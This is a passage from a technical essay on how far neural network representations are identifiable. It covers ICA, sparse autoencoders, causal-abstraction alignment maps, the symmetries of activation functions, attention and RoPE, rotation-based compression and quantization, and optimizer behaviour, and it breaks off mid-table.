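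Comparisons within one unit are safer than comparisons between units. For example, if one unit tracks temperature and another tracks current, three inputs might have the activations (2, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 1). The first input is then at distance 3 from both of the others. If we multiply the current unit by 10 and compensate in the next layer, the first input is at distance 30 from the second but still at distance 3 from the third. On the first input, the current unit also goes from smaller than the temperature unit to larger. But the current unit is still four times as large on the second input as on the first. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would give all rescaled versions the same distances, but those distances would depend on the dataset, as they do with whitening.

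### Unique coordinates can be the wrong ones

A coordinate can be unique without matching anything that people have a word for. Suppose that in the circuit example, resistance depends on temperature as R = 0.8T + 0.6e, in standardized units, where T and e are independent Laplace variables, and that a network's activations are an invertible mixture of T and R. They are then also an invertible mixture of T and e, so ICA finds T and e in every training run and never finds R. The coordinate e is the part of resistance that temperature doesn't explain, and its correlation with resistance is only 0.6. It may be a useful quantity, but labelling it "resistance" would be wrong, however many runs reproduced it.

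Correlated factors therefore don't necessarily make the axes less unique, but they can keep the unique axes from matching the factors. Recovering the factors then takes information beyond a single distribution of activations. With sparse readouts, this information comes from the variety of tasks. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) use interventions on the factors instead. They prove that if the mixing is linear, one "hard" intervention per factor is enough. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, such as by setting resistance at random regardless of temperature. A "soft" intervention only changes how resistance responds to temperature. With soft interventions alone, one can recover each factor only up to a mixture with the factors that influence it, so the recovered resistance could still contain an unknown amount of temperature.

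Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in language models, approximate each activation vector by a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each dictionary vector as a concept. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call such a model identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same weights, up to order and sign. They chose this definition because researchers can measure agreement between runs, but can't check whether a model has found the true concepts without already knowing them.

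The same dictionary can still allow different weights. Take the four vectors

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

The activation (1, 1, 0) equals both a + b and c + d. Both sums are exact and use two vectors each, so the activation doesn't determine which two concepts are present. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that the weights are nearly unique if the dictionary rules out such coincidences among combinations that occur in the data, the reconstruction error is low, and the concepts occur together in varied enough patterns.

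The solution that best meets an autoencoder's training objective can fail to recover the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from five orthogonal features, with an average of two active per input. An autoencoder that was allowed two active units per input learned the features exactly. When they lowered the limit to an average of 1.8 and started training from this correct solution, training moved away from it. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the units for those four each picked up a component of it, positive or negative depending on the sign of the correlation.

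The objective itself causes this. In a larger simulation, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only five units per input. The mixed units it learned had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Selecting for the lowest error would therefore have ruled out the correct autoencoder. Having too few units in total can have a similar effect. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that when an autoencoder has one unit for two features, and one feature occurs only with the other, a mixture of the two always gives the lowest error.

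To find the right sparsity level without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the one at which the dictionary vectors are closest to orthogonal on average. This worked in their simulations, where the true features were orthogonal by construction. In a language model, whether features are orthogonal depends on the choice of inner product, so using this method to choose the axes requires first justifying an inner product.

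## Nonlinear freedom, from arbitrary maps to separate distortion of each coordinate

Linear independent component analysis works because mixing independent non-Gaussian factors with a matrix makes them dependent, so searching for independent components recovers the original axes. This argument fails when the mixing can be nonlinear, because a nonlinear map can turn any independent continuous factors into mixtures that are also independent.

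### Remixing independent factors

Suppose two factors are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. Matching percentiles converts each to a standard normal variable, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new independent standard normal variables, which can each be converted back to a uniform variable. The results are independent and uniform like the originals, but each depends on both factors. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), and (0.9, 0.9) becomes (0.50, 0.97), so changing only the second factor changes both new coordinates. The same steps work for independent factors with other continuous distributions, since matching percentiles makes any of them normal.

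An older construction, by Darmois in 1952, starts from the observed variables and is described in the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023). For example, suppose we have people's heights and weights, and we replace each weight by its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so no information is lost. Height therefore qualifies as an independent component of the data. Weight also qualifies if we instead replace height by its percentile among people of the same weight, as does almost any combination of the two. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) extended the construction to any number of variables by adding them one at a time. We can also give each component any continuous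 distribution, so requiring the components to be non-Gaussian no longer helps identify them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved an impossibility theorem for disentanglement, which means giving each factor its own coordinate. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every original factor. The new coordinates generate the same data if the generating process first undoes the map. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original factors from the new coordinates, so its learned coordinates must mix at least one of the two sets.

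The theorem doesn't rule out success on particular data, because real data and the choice of architecture could together favour the right factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress each input into a short random code and reconstruct the input from it. They compared six training methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds.

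The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. If separate runs had agreed up to reordering and rescaling, their scores would have been nearly the same, so the runs evidently differed by more than that.

Locatello and colleagues also could not find a reliable way to pick the good runs without knowing the factors. Settings that had scored best on one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time with the same images and score but a different seed. On different images, this fell to 59.3%. The networks were small by today's standards, but the theorem applies to networks of any size.

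### What survives every invertible map

If two networks' activations can differ by any invertible map, few claims about one network's activations must also hold for the other's. Two inputs have the same activations in one network exactly when they have the same activations in the other. Both sets of activations contain the same total information, so a decoder of unlimited complexity is equally accurate on both. Replacing the whole activation vector for one input with the vector for another has the same effect in both networks, provided the later layers compensate for the map.

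Requiring the map and its inverse to be continuous preserves a little more. For example, if the activations for the days of the week lie on a closed loop, they still do after the map, though its shape may change. But the map can change which coordinates, directions and subspaces carry a concept, and a linear probe that worked before can fail afterwards.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to try to locate concepts in a network by changing part of its activations and observing the output. They propose an algorithm that the network might implement and choose an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which turns a hidden vector into new coordinates. They assign a separate block of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. Then they run the network on one input, replace a block with its value from another input, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network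 finish. The swap succeeds if the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same change to its variable. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually restrict φ to orthogonal maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, under these conditions:

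- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs have different hidden vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The result covers swaps whose inserted values come from real inputs or from other such swaps. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely meet the condition that different inputs produce different hidden vectors. The condition on outputs can fail in theory if the final layer is too narrow for the vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

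The theorem holds because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden vector, so φ can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and put the value in the assigned block. A swap may then produce a combination of blocks that no input produces, which φ⁻¹ can map to any unused hidden vector that leads to the right output. The alignment map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, while the network may compute its answer in some other way.

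In practice one has to learn φ from examples. Sutter and colleagues first used a small network that received two pairs of vectors and judged whether the pairs were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. They tested an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With orthogonal maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, as in earlier work. With nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the restriction to orthogonal maps. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. But for another algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

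They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. In the proposed algorithm, a single variable records the order in which the names appear, which determines the answer. Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. For the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

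The maps also worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorized the training examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. An algorithm based on the order of names should work for any names, so part of what the map had learned was specific to particular names. Testing φ on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, though passing it wouldn't prove that the network uses the algorithm.

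Another response is to allow only simple alignment maps. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of orthogonal maps rose during training along with the model's own, so they seem a better guide to what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Orthogonal maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Researchers debating probe complexity faced the same trade-off and didn't settle it either.

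*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of maps as part of the wider question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Restricting φ to linear maps therefore relies on an uncertain assumption about how a network stores information, and it could miss real variables.

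Even a perfect match under interventions doesn't show where a network represents a variable of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that any invertible change of the network's variables carries an exact match over to the new variables, though it can change where the algorithm's variables are located. A claim about location also needs a division of the network's variables into blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm, and a map that mixes the blocks destroys that division.

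### Using an observed variable

Extra information about the factors can remove most of the nonlinear freedom. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. They assume that the factors are independent of each other at each value of u, but that their distributions change with u. In the simplest version, the density of factor zᵢ is proportional to

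Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Tᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u))

where Qᵢ and Tᵢ are fixed functions and only λᵢ depends on u. For a Gaussian factor with mean 0 and a changing variance, Tᵢ(zᵢ) is zᵢ².

Suppose the data x are an invertible function of the factors, without noise. Comparing the density of the same x at two values of u cancels everything that doesn't depend on u, including the effect of the unknown mixing:

log [p(x | u) / p(x | u₀)] = Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ)(λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)) + c(u)

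This has the same form as the log-odds of a classifier, with the values Tᵢ(zᵢ) in place of the embedding, so the earlier argument applies. With n factors and n + 1 sufficiently varied values of u, if two models fit the data equally well, their values of T differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift.

For Gaussian factors with changing variances, the matrix can't mix the factors. Suppose that one model's first factor z₁ and another model's factors v₁ and v₂ satisfy

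z₁² = av₁² + bv₂² + c

Wherever z₁ is 0, the left-hand side has zero slope in every direction. With two factors, this happens along a whole curve. If a and b were both nonzero, the right-hand side would have zero slope only at the point v₁ = v₂ = 0. So either a or b must be zero, and z₁ depends on only one of the other model's factors.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough smoothness, the only remaining ambiguities are the order of the coordinates and a separate function applied to each, provided that the functions Tᵢ are not monotonic or that each factor has two or more of them. However, rotations can still mix Gaussian factors whose means change with u while their variances stay fixed.

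In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered the factors with a mean correlation above 0.95, while three autoencoders that ignored the segments failed. This is better than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem would allow the method to recover the cube of a factor, which has a correlation of only 0.77 with the factor itself if the factor is normally distributed. The published paper also claimed the result for discrete data, but they withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover models that generate text.

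*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) instead trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u is replaced at random. The best possible classifier has to learn the ratio of p(x | u) to p(x), which contains the same information about the factors as the comparison above.

### Using interventions

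Interventions on the factors can take the place of u. In the electric circuit, suppose someone sets resistance at random, regardless of temperature, first from one distribution q₁ and then from another, q₂. The mixing and the behaviour of all the other factors stay the same, so they cancel from the ratio of the two data densities:

p₁(x) / p₂(x) = q₁(R) / q₂(R)

The ratio depends only on resistance, however complicated the mixing is. If the ratio always rises with resistance, it is an invertible function of resistance. Comparing one intervention with the undisturbed circuit wouldn't be enough, because the undisturbed distribution of resistance depends on temperature, so the ratio would too. Varici and colleagues prove that one hard intervention per factor is enough for linear mixing, and that two per factor are enough for general invertible mixing.

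Such methods can often recover each coordinate only up to its own invertible function. For example, if we replace temperature by its cube and have the generating process take the cube root first, the data stay the same. Factors that were independent stay independent, and an intervention on temperature alone still changes only one coordinate. Fixing the scale requires a further assumption, such as a known distribution for each factor or a linear mixing.

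### Cubing each coordinate

Suppose two networks agree except that the first has coordinates z₁ and z₂, while the second has z₁³ and z₂³. Coordinate values of 0, 1 and 2 in the first network become 0, 1 and 8 in the second.

| | Original | Cubed | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of three inputs | 0 < 1 < 2 | 0 < 1 < 8 | Yes |
| Inputs above a threshold | z₁ > 1.5 selects the last | z₁³ > 3.375 selects the last | Yes |
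| Steps between inputs | 1 and 1 | 1 and 7 | No |
| Average of lowest and highest | 1, equal to the middle input | 4, above the middle input | No |
| Differences (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 0) to (2, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (7, 1) | No |

A decreasing function would reverse the order, and the threshold would then select the inputs below it. Medians and rank correlations are preserved in the same way as order, and so are decision trees that compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti warn that in the simplest models a method may recover only the square of a factor. Even order is then lost, because −2 and 2 become the same value.

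After each coordinate is cubed, no linear readout can recover z₁ + z₂ for all inputs. The inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) have sums of 0, 2, 2 and 2, and cubing moves them to (0, 0), (8, 0), (0, 8) and (1, 1). A linear readout that gets the first three sums right must have a constant of 0 and weights of 0.25, so it gives 0.5 for the last input instead of 2. A decoder can still recover the sum by taking cube roots first.

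Pushing an activation along one axis still changes only one factor, but by an amount that depends on the starting point. Adding 1 to the cubed coordinate moves the factor from 0 to 1, from 1 to 1.26, or from 2 to 2.08. A researcher could therefore report that an axis controls temperature alone, but not that a push of a given size always raises temperature by the same amount.

### Distances measured through a decoder

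Distances between latent points can be well defined even when their coordinates are not. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, study generative models in which a decoder turns latent coordinates into data. They define the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them, where each path's length is measured in data space after decoding.

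Suppose the latent coordinate z runs from 1 to 2 and the decoder outputs z itself. An equivalent model uses the coordinate z³, which runs from 1 to 8, and a decoder that takes the cube root. The latent endpoints are 1 apart in the first model and 7 apart in the second, but the decoded path runs from 1 to 2 in both, so its length is 1.

With more coordinates, this means using the inner product uᵀJᵀJv, where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at the given point. When the latent coordinates change, the change in J exactly cancels the change in u and v, so lengths, angles and volumes stay the same.

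The proof assumes that the latent space is bounded and closed, that the decoder is smooth, and that different latent points always give different data. Moving in any latent direction must change the output to first order, and all the decoders under comparison must produce the same set of outputs. Syrota and colleagues also show that ordinary straight-line distances are identifiable only if the decoded surface has no curvature, which rules out a sphere.

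They trained 30 models from different seeds on images of handwritten digits and another 30 on photographs of faces. In each model, they measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images. Relative to their averages, the decoder-based distances varied less between models than the straight-line distances did. This was true even for the faces, where the decoder wasn't guaranteed to give different outputs for different latent points.

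The distances still depend on how one measures distance in the data. Comparing images by their pixels, for example, could give different distances from comparing them by what they show. The method also doesn't identify separate factors, because it gives the latent space no preferred axes.

Applying it to a language model would require a decoder. The later layers could serve as one, with distances measured between output probabilities, much as in the information geometry of Park and colleagues. But if two different hidden vectors give the same probabilities, the condition on different outputs fails, and the distance between them could be zero even though they affect other parts of the network differently.

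## How activation functions and architecture limit rotation

Activation functions block most changes of coordinates. In parts of a transformer without an activation function, the attention mechanism and normalization steps determine which changes remain possible.

### Which matrices pass through an activation function

Let h be a hidden layer's vector just before the activation function σ acts on each coordinate. Suppose we change the incoming weights so that h becomes Ah. The next layer can compensate if some invertible matrix B satisfies

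σ(Ah) = Bσ(h)

for every h, because its weights can then absorb B⁻¹. The matrices A that have such a B were worked out by Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.

Rotating a vector by 45 degrees before applying the activation function ReLU (σ), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not equivalent to applying any matrix B after it. For example, ReLU turns h = (0, −1) into (0, 0), so Bσ(h) is (0, 0) for every B. Rotating h first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0).

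For a general σ, differentiate coordinate i of both sides with respect to h_j:

σ′(Σ_k a_ik h_k) a_ij = b_ij σ′(h_j)

If row i of A has a second nonzero entry, a_ik, then varying h_k with h_j fixed leaves the right-hand side unchanged, while the sum inside σ′ on the left takes every possible value. So σ′ must be constant, and σ is a straight line. For any other activation function, each row of A has a single nonzero entry, and A is a permutation with scaling. The argument also covers functions with a few kinks, such as ReLU.

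It remains to find which scale factors each function allows, and for that a single neuron is enough.

| Activation function | Allowed changes to h | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, positive scaling | The same reordering and scaling |
| tanh | Reordering, sign flips | The same reordering and flips |
| GELU | Reordering | The same reordering |
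| Sigmoid | Reordering | The same reordering |

Zhao and colleagues describe the sign flips for tanh. No other scaling factor works, because tanh levels off at −1 and 1 no matter how much its input is scaled.

Scaling the input to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not scale the output by exactly the same factor. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. For large positive inputs, GELU(h) is almost equal to h, so the output scales almost exactly with the input.

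The sigmoid has slightly more freedom than the table shows. Flipping the sign of its input turns an activation s into 1 − s. A matrix B can't add the constant 1, but the next layer usually has a bias that can absorb it. A sigmoid neuron with an activation of 0.9 could therefore have an activation of 0.1 in an equivalent network.

These limits assume the equation must hold for every h. If it only had to hold on real data, and some ReLU neurons never received a negative input there, ReLU would leave those neurons' inputs unchanged and more matrices would satisfy the equation. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's, allow fewer matrices, because the layers they join must share one permutation and one set of scale factors.

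### Joining layers of different networks

Godfrey and colleagues first tested the result within one network. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and changed the coordinates just before an activation function. They then froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with positive scaling than after a random rotation.

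They then tested whether the same maps relate networks trained from different seeds. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer, and trained only that layer. The original networks were about 91% accurate, and the joined network was nearly as accurate when the connecting layer could be any linear map. When it was limited to a permutation and positive scaling, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Low-rank matrices did worse than this limited map, although they have more trainable parameters.

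Reordering and rescaling account for much of the difference between two training runs, but not all of it, so the neurons of one network are not simply reordered copies of the other's. The result also depends on the architecture. Inside the residual blocks of ResNet20, a deeper image network, permutation with scaling did worse than every low-rank map tested. It also did badly in vision transformers, as one would expect, because the networks were joined at points with no activation function.

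### Gated units

Llama and many later language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU in place of an ordinary neuron. Each unit computes two numbers from its input, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g) · u

where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. The next matrix multiplies this activation by the unit's output weights.

We can multiply u by any nonzero number c and divide the output weights by c without changing the network's function. We cannot rescale the gating branch's preactivation g this way. Doubling g from 1 to 2 multiplies SiLU(g) by 2.41, but doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies it by 0.89, so no single factor can compensate. We can still reorder the units if we reorder both branches and the output weights in the same way.

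The sign of a SwiGLU activation is arbitrary because c can be negative. So a unit's top examples in one version of the model can be its bottom examples in another.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head moves information between tokens. From each token's vector x in the residual stream, it computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The inner product of one token's query with another's key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix W_O and adds it to the stream.

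No activation function acts on the queries and keys separately. For any invertible matrix Λ of the head's size, we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K. The scores stay the same:

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk

Queries follow the displacement law, and keys follow the readout law. Values can be transformed independently of both. Averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first, so replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible M.

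*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product, two attention layers that compute the same function can differ only by the maps Λ and M within each head and by the order of the heads. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. Heads can't mix with one another, because each has its own softmax. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share Λ and M.

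Rescaling, the simplest of these maps, can mislead a method that measures a head's importance from its gradients. If we multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c, the gradient of the loss is divided by c for the query weights and multiplied by c for the key weights. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that suitably rescaling each head can put the heads in any order by gradient size.

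Kim also tried this on a sentiment classifier, comparing two versions that made identical predictions. A pruning rule based on gradient size removed 22 heads from each, but four of the 22 differed between versions. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, which used rescalings Kim chose, but even the mildest rescalings changed some of the rankings.

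### Rotary position encoding

Most current language models tell attention heads where tokens are by rotary position encoding (RoPE). It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between a query and a key then depends on their relative position τ:

qᵀR(τ)k

Here q and k are the vectors before rotation, and R(τ) rotates every pair by the angle for that distance.

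With RoPE, a change of query and key coordinates has to leave the attention score unchanged at every distance τ, so it has to commute with all the rotations R(τ). It can't mix two pairs of coordinates, because RoPE rotates them at different speeds. Within one pair, the only matrices that commute with rotations are rotations multiplied by a scale factor. Tran and colleagues prove that no other changes of coordinates are possible for queries and keys. RoPE doesn't act on values, so it doesn't restrict their changes of coordinates.

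*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that RoPE reduces the number of free parameters left in each head from the square of the head's size to one per coordinate. For a head of size 128, that is a reduction from 16,384 to 128. A model with RoPE and 32 query heads that share eight sets of keys has 1,024 in total, compared with 524,288 for 32 heads without RoPE or shared keys.

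The small number is misleading because, as Yao and colleagues point out, each pair can have its own scale factor, and unequal scaling is enough to change lengths and angles.

### Rotations of the residual stream

Every block of a transformer reads from the residual stream through a normalization step. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

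The gains treat coordinates differently, so they seem to block rotation. But a linear map always follows, and its weights can absorb them, leaving every gain at 1. What remains of RMSNorm only divides by a length, and a rotation Q doesn't change lengths:

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x)

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the whole model then gives the same outputs if every matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes QW and every matrix that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. This includes the token embeddings and the unembedding. All the layers have to use the same Q because the stream adds up their outputs.

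A shear can't pass through RMSNorm, because it changes the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix can undo that. *DOTResize* (2025), a method that shrinks models by merging neurons, uses general invertible matrices, so it must split each one into a rotation, which passes through RMSNorm, and a remainder, which it handles separately. A uniform change of scale also passes through, because RMSNorm divides it out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

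LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. This singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For example, the subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). Rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees first gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the mean then leaves (−0.71, 0.71), which no matrix can produce from the zero vector.

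Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by subtracting the mean earlier, in the matrices that write to the stream. LayerNorm's own subtraction then does nothing, and the model becomes an RMSNorm model that allows any rotation. The conversion works because LayerNorm already removes the stream's component along the all-ones direction before it reaches any block. That component can take any value without affecting the outputs, but it contributes to every cosine between raw stream vectors. Subtracting each vector's mean before computing cosines removes this contribution.

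### Compression by rotation

Engineers use these rotations to make models smaller and faster. SliceGPT runs the model on sample texts, rotates the residual stream to align its coordinates with the directions of greatest variance, and deletes the coordinates that vary least. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so only the deletion causes errors. Ashkboos and colleagues use a different rotation for each block, which requires an extra matrix on the residual connection.

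After slicing off 25% of the residual stream's dimensions, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 96% of its average accuracy on five tasks without further training. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.32 to 4.60, and it needed 66% of the original computing time per token on one type of GPU. Deleting the columns with the smallest norms in the original coordinates instead raised perplexity into the thousands after just a few deletions. The directions of greatest variance rotate with the data, so slicing removes the same information from every rotated copy of a model, while deleting by column norm removes different information from each.

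Rotation also helps with quantization, which stores numbers in a few bits. One very large coordinate forces wide gaps between the values that the format can represent. A rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest entry. *QuaRot* (2024) applies random rotations like this so that models can run with 4-bit numbers. The later *SpinQuant* trains the rotations, because different random ones gave very different results after rounding.

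Newer methods use more of the transformations that leave a network's output unchanged. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) combines a rotation of the residual stream with scaled rotations of query-key pairs, an invertible matrix for each head's values, and the rescaling of SwiGLU units. The resulting 4-bit models ran up to 3.9 times as fast as the originals. They roughly matched or beat most earlier methods in accuracy, but were slightly less accurate than one that was up to 29% slower. The theorem behind the query-key step wrongly permits reflections within a pair, which reverse the direction of the positional rotation and so change the attention scores.

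Researchers disagree about how useful the query-key freedom is. *GaugeQuant* (2026) leaves it unused, on the grounds that one angle per pair is too little to suppress large values. That count omits the scale factors, which *QuantMLA* (2026) uses along with the angles to compress stored keys.

*La RoSA* (2025) chooses rotations that make more activations negligible, so that the model can skip them, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) chooses rotations that make the weight matrices easier to approximate with structured ones. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use rotation in training. Their optimizer rotates the gradients before each update and reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. They hypothesize that it works by exploiting the rotational freedom of the residual stream and of queries and keys.

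### What one can safely report at each site

| Site | Remaining freedom | Safe to report | Depends on coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reordering, positive scaling | Which inputs activate a neuron | Comparisons between neurons |
| SwiGLU layer | Reordering, nonzero scaling | Ratio of one unit's activations on two inputs | Signs, comparisons between units |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible map per head; with RoPE, a scaled rotation of each pair | Attention scores | Lengths, cosines between keys |
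| Values | Any invertible map per head | What the head writes to the stream | Lengths, cosines between values |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotation, one overall scale | Cosines, ratios of lengths | Single coordinates |

The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V don't depend on an attention head's internal coordinates, because Λ cancels from the first and M from the second. With RoPE, the query-key product becomes a family of matrices W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, one for each distance τ. These products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. A rotation Q turns W_QᵀW_K into QW_QᵀW_KQᵀ, so the individual entries mean little, but the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, stay the same. One has to fold the RMSNorm gains into the weights first, because equivalent models can divide the same factors differently between gains and weights.

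Even with RoPE, the cosines between keys in one head can change without changing the attention scores. Suppose a head has two pairs of coordinates and the keys (1, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which are at right angles. The query (1, 0, 1, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 1 at distance zero. Doubling the first pair in every key and halving it in every query changes the keys to (2, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.51. The query becomes (0.5, 0, 1, 0), and the scores are still 3 and 1. Scores at other distances don't change either, because scaling a pair commutes with rotating it.

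Some models normalize queries and keys within each head before applying RoPE. If learned gains follow the normalization, they still allow the same unequal rescaling. Without gains, that rescaling is impossible, and the remaining rotations preserve cosines between keys.

Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding some stored keys, chosen by their cosines with other keys in the same head. KeyDiff can therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. It may still work well on existing models, but its cosines can't explain what those models compute.

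As a replacement, Yao and colleagues propose the distance

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂)

where E averages over the queries that occur. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key takes the place of the other. In the example, with its single query, the distance is 2 both before and after the rescaling. It depends on which texts supply the queries, but every equivalent set of weights gives the same answer.

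## How optimizers pick out coordinate axes

Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its outputs unchanged, but training might still favour some axes over others. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, determines which of many equivalent sets of weights a training run reaches. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, scales each weight's update separately, so it can reach different solutions from two starting points that differ only by a rotation.

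### One training step in two coordinate systems

Gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a second run starts from Rθ, where R is orthogonal, and that its loss at Rθ equals the first run's loss at θ. Its gradient is Rg, so its first step leads to

Rθ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg)

This is the first run's result, rotated. The same holds at every later step. It also holds with momentum (a running average of past gradients), because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating the average of the original gradients.

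The argument fails for a general invertible matrix A, because the gradient g becomes A⁻ᵀg under the readout rule, while a step has to become Ag under the displacement rule. These are equal for every g only if A is orthogonal. Gradient descent therefore trains a network equivalently after its coordinates are rotated, but not after they are stretched.

For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, after bias correction, these averages are g and g², so every weight moves by about the learning rate η against the sign of its gradient, however large the gradient is. If g = (3, 1) and η = 0.1, the step is about (−0.1, −0.1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83), but the step in the new coordinates is still about (−0.1, −0.1), so the direction Adam moves in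 depends on the choice of axes.

| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original coordinates | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
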